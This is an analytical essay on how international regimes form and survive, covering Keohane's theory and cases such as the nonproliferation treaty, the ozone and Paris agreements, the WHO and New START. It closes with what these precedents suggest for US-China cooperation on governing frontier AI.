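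In Beijing in November 2014, Obama and Xi announced their national climate targets together. The United States would cut its emissions 26% to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China would stop increasing its carbon dioxide emissions by around 2030 and get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources. Each country chose its own target, which avoided the division between rich and developing countries that had led the Senate to reject Kyoto's approach. The announcement also offered a compromise on that division: it repeated the old principle that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", but added that these depend on "different national circumstances", which can change as a country grows richer. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 uses the same formula.

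The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties with at least 55% of world emissions to enter into force. By the official figures, China accounted for about 20% and the United States for about 18%. If both had stayed out, the agreement would have needed countries with 55 of the remaining 62 percentage points, so Russia, with about 7.5%, could have blocked it alone, as could India and Japan together. On 3 September 2016, Obama and Xi handed their ratifications to the UN secretary-general in Hangzhou. Other countries then needed to supply only 17 points, which they did within five weeks. The agreement took effect on 4 November, less than a year after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years.

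China had its own reasons to act. Smog had become a political problem in its cities, and its companies were becoming the largest makers of solar panels. The targets were not legally binding, and China's target let its emissions keep rising for years. As with many of the superpowers' Cold War treaties, the two sponsors, the United States and China, agreed on something that neither found very burdensome. Their agreement still made it harder for other governments to use American or Chinese inaction as an excuse.

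### Nuclear talks and reactor sales

China has not accepted a similar partnership on nuclear arms. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" reductions, as Gill and Medeiros note. The American and Russian stockpiles are now more than four fifths below their peaks, but China still says they are too large for it to take part. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. Gibbons called this a nonstarter for a country with about 300 warheads when the other two had more than 4,000 each.

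That argument is getting weaker, though it still has some force. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by 2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that this growth also makes it harder for Washington and Moscow to agree on limits between themselves. China held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, but suspended them in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2025 its foreign ministry called three-way disarmament talks neither reasonable nor realistic.

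China also sets looser conditions than the United States for its nuclear customers. The United States and its allies generally sell reactors only to countries that accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives international inspectors wider access. China has had its own version in force since 2002, but Gibbons found little evidence that China or Russia asks buyers to accept one. The Quincy Institute reports that both have rejected American demands to require it of buyers. China has kept building power reactors in Pakistan, which does not allow inspections of all its nuclear activities. China says agreements from before 2004 cover these sales, but the United States disputes this. A country that dislikes the stricter inspections can therefore look for another seller, which is the kind of competition the Nuclear Suppliers Group was founded to limit.

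## Whether regimes survive when a founder declines or leaves

When the state that built a regime grows weaker or leaves, the other members may still want to keep it. Under the simplest version of hegemonic stability theory, they will fail. *After Hegemony* (1984), by the American political scientist Robert Keohane, gives the best-known reasons to expect otherwise. American economic dominance had faded over the previous decade, and the trade and monetary bodies founded in the 1940s had become weaker but still worked.

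Keohane argues that regimes are harder to create than to maintain. It is hard for governments to find out whether their partners will keep their word, so they pass up deals that would benefit everyone. He compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will not pay the full price of a sound one, so the owners of sound cars do not sell. A regime reduces the problem by setting standards for judging conduct, keeping officials in regular contact and collecting information that all members can use. But states must build the regime before they have any of this help.

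Suppose a regime costs its members 40 to negotiate and 6 a year to run, and brings them benefits worth 10 a year. Their net gain of 4 a year covers the cost of negotiating it in ten years. Then the founder leaves, and the remaining members must pay the whole running cost for benefits worth only 7 a year. They still gain 1 a year by keeping the regime, and would abandon it only if its benefits to them fell below 6 a year. But they would probably never negotiate it from scratch, because recovering that cost would take forty years.

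Members also have reasons to obey rules that hurt them in a particular case. Keohane puts little weight on formal retaliation, which other governments find burdensome. By the early 1980s, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had used its retaliation clause only once, without effect. He relies more on reputation, because a government that breaks its word in one regime will find it harder to make agreements in others. But he concedes that some projects, such as sharing research, will fail without strong states, even if weak states join eagerly because they have much to gain and little to give.

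Sceptics such as Susan Strange and John Mearsheimer, as E-International Relations summarises them, reply that regimes are by-products of power and change when power shifts. Krasner's *Regimes and the limits of realism* (1982) uses the image of tectonic plates to argue that power can shift for some time before the rules do. He added that regimes may in turn affect their members' power, a larger role than most sceptics would accept.

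Keohane expected the lag between American decline and the disruption of regimes to be "quite long", so both sides predict that a regime will outlive its founder's dominance by some years. A regime's survival can't refute a sceptic who never specifies the length of the delay. It is more useful to ask which regimes fail. If Keohane is right, they should mostly be the ones that the remaining members no longer gain from.

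### The nonproliferation treaty after the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union, which had drafted the NPT with the United States, dissolved in December 1991. Russia took its place in the treaty, so the regime still had both founders, though one was now much weaker. This happened shortly before 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years would end and its members had to decide whether to extend it.

Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that nuclear weapons spread less widely after the Soviet Union collapsed, although many scholars had expected them to spread more without two superpowers to discipline their allies. A state under pressure from one superpower could no longer turn to the other, which was the central danger in Coe and Vaynman's model. The United States also had a stronger motive to stop new nuclear states, since a bomb was now almost the only way for a weaker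 country to resist American conventional forces. In the 1990s 51 states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, compared with 28 in the 1980s. New countries that emerged from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia inflate the figure, but China, France, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil also joined.

In 1995 the United States succeeded in making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, which it and the Soviet Union had wanted but failed to achieve in 1968. The United States began by working out how many votes it needed. An extension required a majority of all the treaty's members, not just of those attending, and only 84 of 140 had come to the 1990 review conference. With the same turnout, supporters would have needed 71 of the 84 votes.

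American officials therefore proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small countries have diplomats. They encouraged Pacific microstates to join the treaty in time to vote, and the US Department of Energy paid for a representative of Palau to attend. 174 states took part. Vice President Al Gore led the American delegation, which had 58 members, compared with 25 in 1985.

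Several governments wanted a shorter extension so that they could keep demanding disarmament in return for the next one. Indonesia proposed renewable periods of 25 years, and Venezuela proposed five years. The United States dealt with them one at a time. President Clinton sent firm messages to Egypt and Mexico, and his secretary of state pointed out that an American aid package had just rescued the Mexican economy. Venezuela's ambassador resigned when his government gave up its opposition. American officials also argued that the treaty would continue even if the conference reached no decision, so opponents of an indefinite extension had little to gain from blocking a decision. On 11 May the members extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote.

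In return, the supporters of disarmament got more frequent meetings, a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and a list of goals that included a test ban and an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons, but none of this was enforceable.

Other scholars give more credit to diplomacy. In his book on the conference, Michal Onderco emphasises the allies and partners, such as Canada, who worked for the extension. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own bombs, also had its own reasons to want a permanent treaty. Craig and colleagues reply that the United States had so many willing partners because it was dominant. One conference cannot settle this disagreement, but Craig and colleagues are probably too dismissive of the concessions, since governments did finish the test ban treaty sixteen months later.

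Either way, the case supports Keohane only modestly. The existing treaty helped the United States, because extending a treaty is easier than writing a new one. But the regime grew stronger while its remaining sponsor was gaining relative power, so it did not have to survive without an enforcer.

### The Paris Agreement without the United States

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement's rules prevented it from taking effect until 4 November 2020. President Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021, so the country was formally outside for 107 days. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026 and left 194 members, including the European Union.

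No other country left the Paris Agreement when the United States first withdrew. Nicaragua and Syria joined after Trump announced the withdrawal, and in 2018 the members agreed on detailed rules for reporting emissions. In late 2020 China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060, and the EU raised its 2030 emissions-reduction target from 40% to 55%.

The record since 2025 is weaker. Only 13 members submitted their 2035 targets by the February 2025 deadline, and about 120 had done so by the end of the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, that November. The American exit is a poor explanation for the delay, because most members had also missed the previous deadline, in 2020. China promised its first absolute cut in emissions, to 7% to 10% below their peak by 2035, which many analysts thought too small. The United States sent no official delegation to Belém. The other governments agreed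 to aim to triple funding to help poor countries adapt, but they did not agree on a plan to move away from fossil fuels.

American money has been harder to replace than American membership. The United States had promised $6 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing countries, and had paid $2 billion when the Trump administration cancelled the remaining $4 billion in 2025. In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. Rejoining the convention may require the Senate's consent, which could make it harder for a later president to return.

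The Paris Agreement survives these shocks partly because it requires little of its members. Each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. When the United States leaves, a country building solar plants because they are cheap has no reason to stop. Reluctant governments gain an excuse to do less, but they could already do less without breaking any rule. The agreement's survival is therefore better evidence that members value its meetings and reporting than that they will make sacrifices when the largest economy is not taking part.

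### The World Health Organization without its largest donor

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, lost more. Trump gave notice of US withdrawal in July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump ordered another withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and the United States left a year later with about $260 million in dues unpaid. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too, but almost all the other members stayed.

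In 2022 and 2023 the United States gave the World Health Organization nearly $1.3 billion, more than any other country. In May 2025 the members agreed to raise their regular dues by 20% and China promised $500 million over five years, but this did not make up for the loss of American funding. The members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the organisation had first proposed. In November 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026.

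Cooperation on rules held up better. Also in May 2025, the members adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics after three years of negotiation, with no votes against it. They postponed one of the hardest questions, how countries that share samples of a dangerous virus would get access to the resulting vaccines. The American absence may have made agreement easier, but it also reduces the treaty's value, because many of the companies that would make those vaccines are American.

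A health agency can still be useful after losing a donor, because countries want to hear about outbreaks abroad whether or not the United States is a member, and a smaller organisation can still pass on reports. But disease control is often a weakest-link good, meaning that every country's protection depends on the least protected one. Cuts first hurt the countries least able to pay for their own laboratories and vaccinators, a decline that does not show up in membership figures.

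Romero and Patrick (2026), in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, find that the second Trump administration's record on international bodies varies by subject and is far more mixed than a simple rejection. The administration still took part in the 2026 ozone talks, for example.

### Treaties with two members

An agreement between two states cannot continue after one of them leaves. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States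 tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

The United States left the INF Treaty partly because Russia had violated it and partly because China, which was never bound by it, had built a large force of the missiles it banned. A restraint regime with two members works only while no third country matters, and the treaty had not been updated to reflect changes in Asia's military balance since 1987. Russia said it would not deploy the missiles first, but in August 2025 it announced that it no longer felt bound by that promise.

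New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The two governments made no formal agreement, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

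Neither government had to build more weapons the next day. Each can still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and new warheads cost money. But satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors used to be able to check. Keohane's argument applies here in reverse, because once the regime stops supplying information, each side has to plan for what the other might be hiding, and a new treaty becomes harder to negotiate.

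### Why a founder turns against its own rules

Keohane's theory is better at explaining why other members would stay than why a founder would leave rules it wrote. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl, 2024) offers a three-stage explanation for the founder's departure. First, a hegemon builds an institution with a few like-minded partners so that it keeps control. Second, the states left out complain and threaten to go elsewhere, and to win their support the hegemon gives the more powerful ones a share in running the institution. Third, because those states' interests differ from the hegemon's, it can no longer get the decisions it wants or block those it dislikes. It cannot easily expel them, so it turns to smaller groups that it can still control.

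The United States set up GATT, the world trade agreement, in the 1940s after consulting mainly Britain and Canada. From the 1980s it prepared new rules with the European Community, Canada and Japan, in a group known as the Quad, and the other members could only accept or reject them. Developing countries objected for decades. In the 2000s the United States and the EU brought Brazil and India, and later China, into the leading group of GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), hoping to complete a new round of talks. But the talks stalled, and the newcomers began to win legal cases against American trade policy.

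American governments of both parties then turned away from the WTO. They blocked appointments to its appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, and pursued separate deals with chosen partners. Obama sought large regional agreements outside the WTO, Trump called it a disaster, and Biden kept the block on judges. This continuity is the best evidence for the theory, because a single president's dislike of international bodies cannot explain it.

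Two other explanations are that the American economy shrank relative to China's and that American voters turned against free trade. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues treat both as parts of their own account, since membership helped the newcomers grow and the newcomers' influence added to American discontent. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to test separately from the other two explanations. They also chose to study trade because they expected the effect to be unusually strong there. Keohane has come to a view similar to theirs, telling the Harvard Political Review that American commitment to international institutions had fallen largely because the United States had less control over them.

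The theory fits the WHO fairly well, since Trump accused it of deferring to China, but it fits the Paris Agreement poorly. The United States had shaped that agreement to suit its Senate, and nobody could outvote it on its own target. It left, returned and left again as the presidency changed hands, so the parties' differing views of climate policy are a simpler explanation.

A founder that wins support by sharing control gives up less at first, but it may later have less reason to stay. The United States avoided this dilemma in the NPT by winning new members without giving them any power over the central rule, which still allows only five states to have nuclear weapons. The ozone treaty's founders mostly gave newcomers money instead of control.

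### When the others can carry on

*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) collects 115 cases from 1945 to 2020 in which the United States stopped supporting an international organisation or agreement. The definition is broad and includes cutting off all funds or failing to ratify a signed treaty. About 65% of the institutions were resilient, meaning that they kept their members, their members' commitment and their regular meetings over the following ten years. The figure was 80% for organisations and 55% for agreements without an organisation of their own.

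Institutions survived more often when they had detailed rules and a large staff, as Keohane's argument predicts, and when more large states remained members. Survival was about 29 percentage points less likely where the United States remained essential to solving the problem or actively undermined the institution from outside. The US role was judged case by case from press reports and other studies, so knowing how a case ended may have influenced the judgement. The measure of resilience also leaves out whether an institution achieved its purpose. Still, the pattern supports Keohane's argument more than the claim that rules follow power after a delay, because the outcome depended on what the remaining members could get from the institution.

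Money is usually the easiest of a founder's contributions to replace, given time. The United States once paid more than 20% of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and caused a financial crisis there when it withdrew its funds in 2011. When the United States rejoined under Biden, UNESCO kept the American share to about 8%. Heinkelmann-Wild says in LMU's *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test* (2025) that the latest American exit therefore does UNESCO much less harm.

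Someone also has to be willing to take over. European governments often did so during the first Trump term. *(De-)Coding "America First"* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2025) counts 41 American challenges to 24 institutions in those years and finds that most of the institutions held up well. Europe has done less since 2025, which Heinkelmann-Wild attributes to the rise of right-wing populists, defence spending, and fear of provoking the United States, which protects Europe from Russia. States that depend on the founder for their security may not take over when they are most needed.

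Replacing the founder's power is harder still. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that did business with Iran. The other five governments wanted to keep the agreement, but they could not make their companies risk losing access to the American market. Iran kept to the limits for about a year without getting the promised trade, then began to exceed them in stages.

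After the United States left, the Iran nuclear agreement still had six members, a detailed text and international inspectors, all of which should help a regime survive. It failed because the American exit removed Iran's reason to comply. If a capable state leaves a ban on a useful weapon, the others may be in danger for as long as they comply, whereas members of a climate agreement still gain something from their own cuts after another state leaves.

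## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The Iran nuclear agreement depended on relief from American sanctions, and few regimes depend so directly on one state. The table compares ten attempts to found a regime. The leadership column uses Young's three forms, and assigning them required some judgement because negotiators often combined them.

| Attempt | Main backers | Leadership | What the backers gave up | Leverage over holdouts | Result |
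|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | United States | Structural, intellectual | Its bombs, but only at the end | None over the Soviet Union | Never took effect |
| Nonproliferation treaty (1968) | United States, Soviet Union | Structural, entrepreneurial | A planned NATO nuclear fleet, but no existing weapons | Aid, protection, nuclear fuel | Five states outside; nine have the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Entrepreneurial, intellectual | Weapons the United States had already renounced | Little | In force, but the Soviet Union cheated |
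| Radiological weapons ban (1979) | United States, Soviet Union | Entrepreneurial | Weapons neither wanted | Little | No treaty |
| Ozone treaty (1987) | United States | All three | Little compared with its expected gains | Trade ban, later a fund | 198 members; chemicals almost gone |
| Comprehensive test ban (1996) | Five recognised nuclear powers, Australia | Entrepreneurial, some structural | Further tests | Criticism, sanctions | Not in force, but tests have almost stopped |
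| Mine ban (1997) | Canada, other middle powers, campaigners | Entrepreneurial, intellectual | Their own mines | Stigma | 162 members, without the major powers |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | European Union; United States until 2001 | Structural, entrepreneurial | Some emissions cuts | Trade terms for Russia | In force, with little effect |
| Internet naming (1998) | United States | Structural, intellectual | Its approval role, in 2016 | The cost of leaving the common root | In use worldwide |
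| Paris Agreement (2015) | United States, China | Structural, entrepreneurial | Only what each chose to offer | Little | In force, with weak targets |

Great powers backed nine of the ten attempts, with results ranging from near-universal acceptance to complete failure. The nonproliferation treaty, the ozone treaty and the naming system achieved the most. In each case, holdouts risked losing something valuable, such as protection, trade or an easy connection to everyone else. This leverage over holdouts fits the results better than the strength of the backers, though leverage is also easier to recognise after a regime has succeeded.

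### Was great-power backing necessary?

The mine ban shows that a regime can exist without a great power behind it. But five of Russia's neighbours have left the ban, which suggests that such a regime is fragile near a great power that stays outside it.

The nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, but all five recognised nuclear powers signed it and stopped testing. Because the states that had to stop were mostly great powers, the halt shows that such powers can restrain themselves without a binding treaty, but not that a restraint regime can work against their wishes.

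A regime can also need a state to take part without needing it as a sponsor. The test ban could not have worked without China's compliance, but China did not have to lead the talks.

The Arctic studies that tested Young's claim about leadership, collected in *Polar politics* (Young and Osherenko, 1993), also tested explanations based on power. Their subjects included fur seals, polar bears, the Svalbard archipelago, the ozone layer and Arctic haze, a form of air pollution. The contributors found regimes that had formed without a hegemon, and concluded that having a hegemon does not guarantee that a regime will form. A research team in Tübingen studied thirteen subjects, most of them in relations between the Eastern and Western blocs, and also found regimes without a hegemon.

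These findings suggest that a regime doesn't need a single dominant state, but not that it can do without great powers. Both superpowers joined the 1973 polar bear agreement, for example, and were parties to many of the East–West regimes.

Leadership by individuals may be harder to do without. Hall's thesis on the origins of the Antarctic Treaty, *International regime formation and leadership* (2023), argues that political leadership is necessary but not sufficient for success. Levy and colleagues expect the search for necessary conditions to be largely fruitless because regimes can form in several ways, but they report that one or more individuals provided leadership at crucial moments in virtually every successful case.

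### Power after a regime has formed

Power might also affect how well a regime works once it exists. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, compared two data sets based on case studies and expert assessments. One, the International Regimes Database, divides 23 environmental regimes into 92 parts. The other, from a project based in Oslo and Seattle, has 37 usable cases from 14 regimes, including nuclear nonproliferation. For each case, experts judged whether power lay mainly with "pushers", who wanted the regime to succeed, or with "laggards".

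The two data sets at first gave opposite results. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes changed behaviour more when pushers were stronger, with an average correlation of 0.40. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.) In the International Regimes Database, the correlation between pushers' power and a regime's contribution to compliance was −0.17. Other statistical methods narrowed the gap but did not close it.

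Breitmeier and his co-authors think power matters mainly where interests clash. In the International Regimes Database, the correlation between power and compliance was 0.53 where states' interests were furthest apart and −0.14 where they largely agreed, which makes sense because states that want the same thing don't need pressure. However, the pattern reversed when the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how much states could gain from breaking the rules. The experts also disagreed about who held power, even in regimes that both data sets cover.

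The results for knowledge were more consistent. A good understanding of the problem was part of every combination of conditions that went with high effectiveness in the database, and all but one in the Oslo-Seattle data. Neither data set can show whether founding a regime requires a great power, because both contain only regimes that states did found.

### Was it sufficient?

Great-power backing was not enough to establish a regime. The United States could not win Soviet consent to the Baruch Plan, and the two superpowers together failed to get a ban on radiological weapons. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had even more great-power signatures, but India and the US Senate could each block its entry into force.

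Sponsors may also break their own rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a compliance dispute in each of five security arrangements. Three involved the Soviet Union or Russia: the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, the end of inspections under New START, and an accusation that Russia had blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. The others concerned Iran's nuclear programme and Syria's use of chemical weapons.

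Five disputes are too few to show that great powers cheat more often than other states, but great powers are harder to punish. Syria lost some of its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council action over its biological weapons.

### The selection problem

It is hard to tell how much great-power backing contributes to a regime's success, because great powers choose which rules to back. They prefer rules that place little burden on them, and other states may find the same rules easy to accept. In that case, the light burden explains both the backing and the success.

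Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made a similar argument about compliance. States comply with most treaties, but often because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance is therefore poor evidence that demanding treaties can work without enforcement.

Suppose that states propose 200 regimes, half of them undemanding for everyone and half demanding. Great powers back 90 of the undemanding regimes and 10 of the demanding ones. Suppose also that this backing has no effect, and that 80% of undemanding regimes and 20% of demanding ones succeed with or without it.

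| | Backed | Of these, succeed | Not backed | Of these, succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Costly | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 100 | 26 |

Backed regimes succeed almost three times as often, even though backing has no effect. The difference disappears if we compare only costly regimes, since a fifth of them succeed with or without backing. Backing can also look less useful than it is, if great powers work hardest for regimes that are in trouble.

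A regime may also require little of its sponsors but a lot of other states. The nonproliferation treaty required states such as West Germany to give up the option of building nuclear weapons, which they valued. The light burden on the sponsors cannot explain why those states joined, so superpower pressure and protection probably influenced their decision. The treaties on seabed weapons and environmental warfare required little of any state, so their success is weak evidence that sponsorship helps.

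There is also evidence against the broader claim that states comply only with undemanding rules. Breitmeier and colleagues report that in the International Regimes Database, regimes with deeper and denser rules contributed more to compliance, with an average correlation of 0.40. But states may accept such rules only where they already intend to cooperate, so this result has a selection problem too.

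The best evidence would come from regimes that great powers made large sacrifices to support, but there are only a few. The INF Treaty required the superpowers to destroy missiles they had recently deployed. START I, which limited their long-range weapons, allowed each side to keep inspectors permanently at certain missile factories and to check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Both treaties show that rivals can make commitments that require sacrifice, but they had too few members to show whether great powers can bring in other states.

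The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, is a better test. It has 193 members, allows inspections in all of them, and required the United States and Russia to destroy the two largest declared stockpiles, which they had done by 2023. Destruction was expensive, but the military sacrifice was smaller than it appears, because Congress had already ordered most of the old American weapons destroyed in 1985. A fair test has to measure how much sponsors valued a weapon before the talks began and include proposals that failed.

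Changes of government offer another comparison, because a great power's position can change while the treaty stays the same. The Kyoto Protocol still entered into force after President Bush rejected it, but Japan and Russia obtained better terms. The loss of American backing changed the concessions needed for agreement more than the likelihood of reaching one. The comparison is imperfect because the Senate had opposed the treaty before Bush took office.

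### How far the comparison carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, reports that nuclear precedents dominate proposals for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. Hatz defends the comparison on modest grounds: it provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, offers warnings from approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These benefits don't require the two technologies to be closely alike.

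Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* argues that the nuclear regime worked because it combined American leadership with a legitimate global institution, and that the United States should lead on AI without monopolising its governance. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of institutional independence, because in 2003 the agency's director contradicted the American position by reporting to the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. This independence probably did make the agency more credible. But one successful regime is not enough to show which factor was essential, and the Soviet Union sponsored the nonproliferation treaty alongside the United States.

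The first difficulty in applying the nuclear precedent is that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. A government can promise other states only what it can make its own companies do, as European governments found when they tried to save the Iran agreement.

The ozone treaty is a closer precedent in this respect, because companies made the CFCs. An AI company that expected strict rules at home would have the same reason as DuPont to want its foreign competitors restricted too. But unlike DuPont, it might have no substitute to sell if the rules limited its most capable models.

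The ozone treaty's trade clause would also be hard to apply to AI models because they can cross borders as files. Computer chips are easier to control because they are physical goods with a concentrated supply chain. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviews, is named after the American nuclear programme Atoms for Peace but is closer in substance to the ozone treaty. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stayed outside.

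Governments also disagree about whether restraint would benefit them. AI has uses across the whole economy, and nobody has an estimate of the costs and benefits of limiting it as persuasive as the one American officials had for CFCs. Even safety work may not always reduce risk. Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz describes, find that it can encourage competitors to release less mature systems sooner.

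Studies of environmental regimes give reason for caution. In the Oslo-Seattle data, the odds of a major improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one when a regime with strong institutions and leadership faced a well-understood problem with little conflict of interest. The odds were one to eight when a weak regime faced a poorly understood problem with sharp conflict. AI is closer to the second situation. Great-power backing might be especially valuable for such problems, but the evidence is ambiguous because the apparent benefit of power reversed where states had most to gain from cheating.

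Agreement about the danger might not be enough either. Governments discussed the Baruch Plan after seeing the destruction of Hiroshima, but the plan still failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that appears to lock in one country's lead. They think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

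The superpowers jointly sponsored the nonproliferation treaty only after both had decided they wanted one. The leading AI states have not shown the same shared purpose. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. The United States helped launch the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had proposed, in 2020. But Backovsky and Bryson report that the first Trump administration insisted on a clause to keep the partnership from developing norms or policy. For the first three years, the steering committee interpreted that clause so broadly that the partnership's experts could not study AI governance.

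Founders can offer a reluctant power more influence in the organisation. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology, and suggest that an AI body will also have to recognise the leading AI powers. But reserved seats attract only states that want the organisation to have some authority. The United States, for example, has still not claimed the seat it could have on the council of the International Seabed Authority.

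## A joint American and Chinese AI regime

During the Cold War, the superpowers negotiated several arms treaties between themselves before bringing in other states. Some analysts want the United States and China to do the same for AI, mainly because the two countries have most of the capability that strict rules would cover. A limit on dangerous AI models would be a restraint regime, so it would have to include every state that could build such models, and for now very few can.

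### Who has frontier AI

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models that the public can use. Chinese companies come next and make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones.

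In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The figure comes from Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI, who measured how long Chinese models had taken to match American ones since 2023. The gap ranged from about four to fourteen months. These measurements cover only released models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller if one country's companies hold back their best models for longer.

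The difference in computing power is greater. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified as of March 2025, and China about 15%. Its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total and may have missed more in China, where companies disclose less.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but the two countries did nothing about others, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. By these estimates, China's participation would make the delay much longer, but a lasting limit would also need other states.

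### The talks from 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation said it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The same year, each government co-sponsored the other's non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

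In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement required about as little sacrifice as the treaty on seabed weapons, since neither country was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision.

The official dialogue then lapsed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). They chose a name and date for the talks during Xi's state visit to Washington that September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and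 a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains nearly the same sentences but calls the subject "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

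Xi used the visit to call for safeguards, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more forthcoming in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

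Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". No published text defines either phrase. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

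The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view, although elsewhere it records things that "the two sides agreed". It does not mention guardrails or the exchange promised for November.

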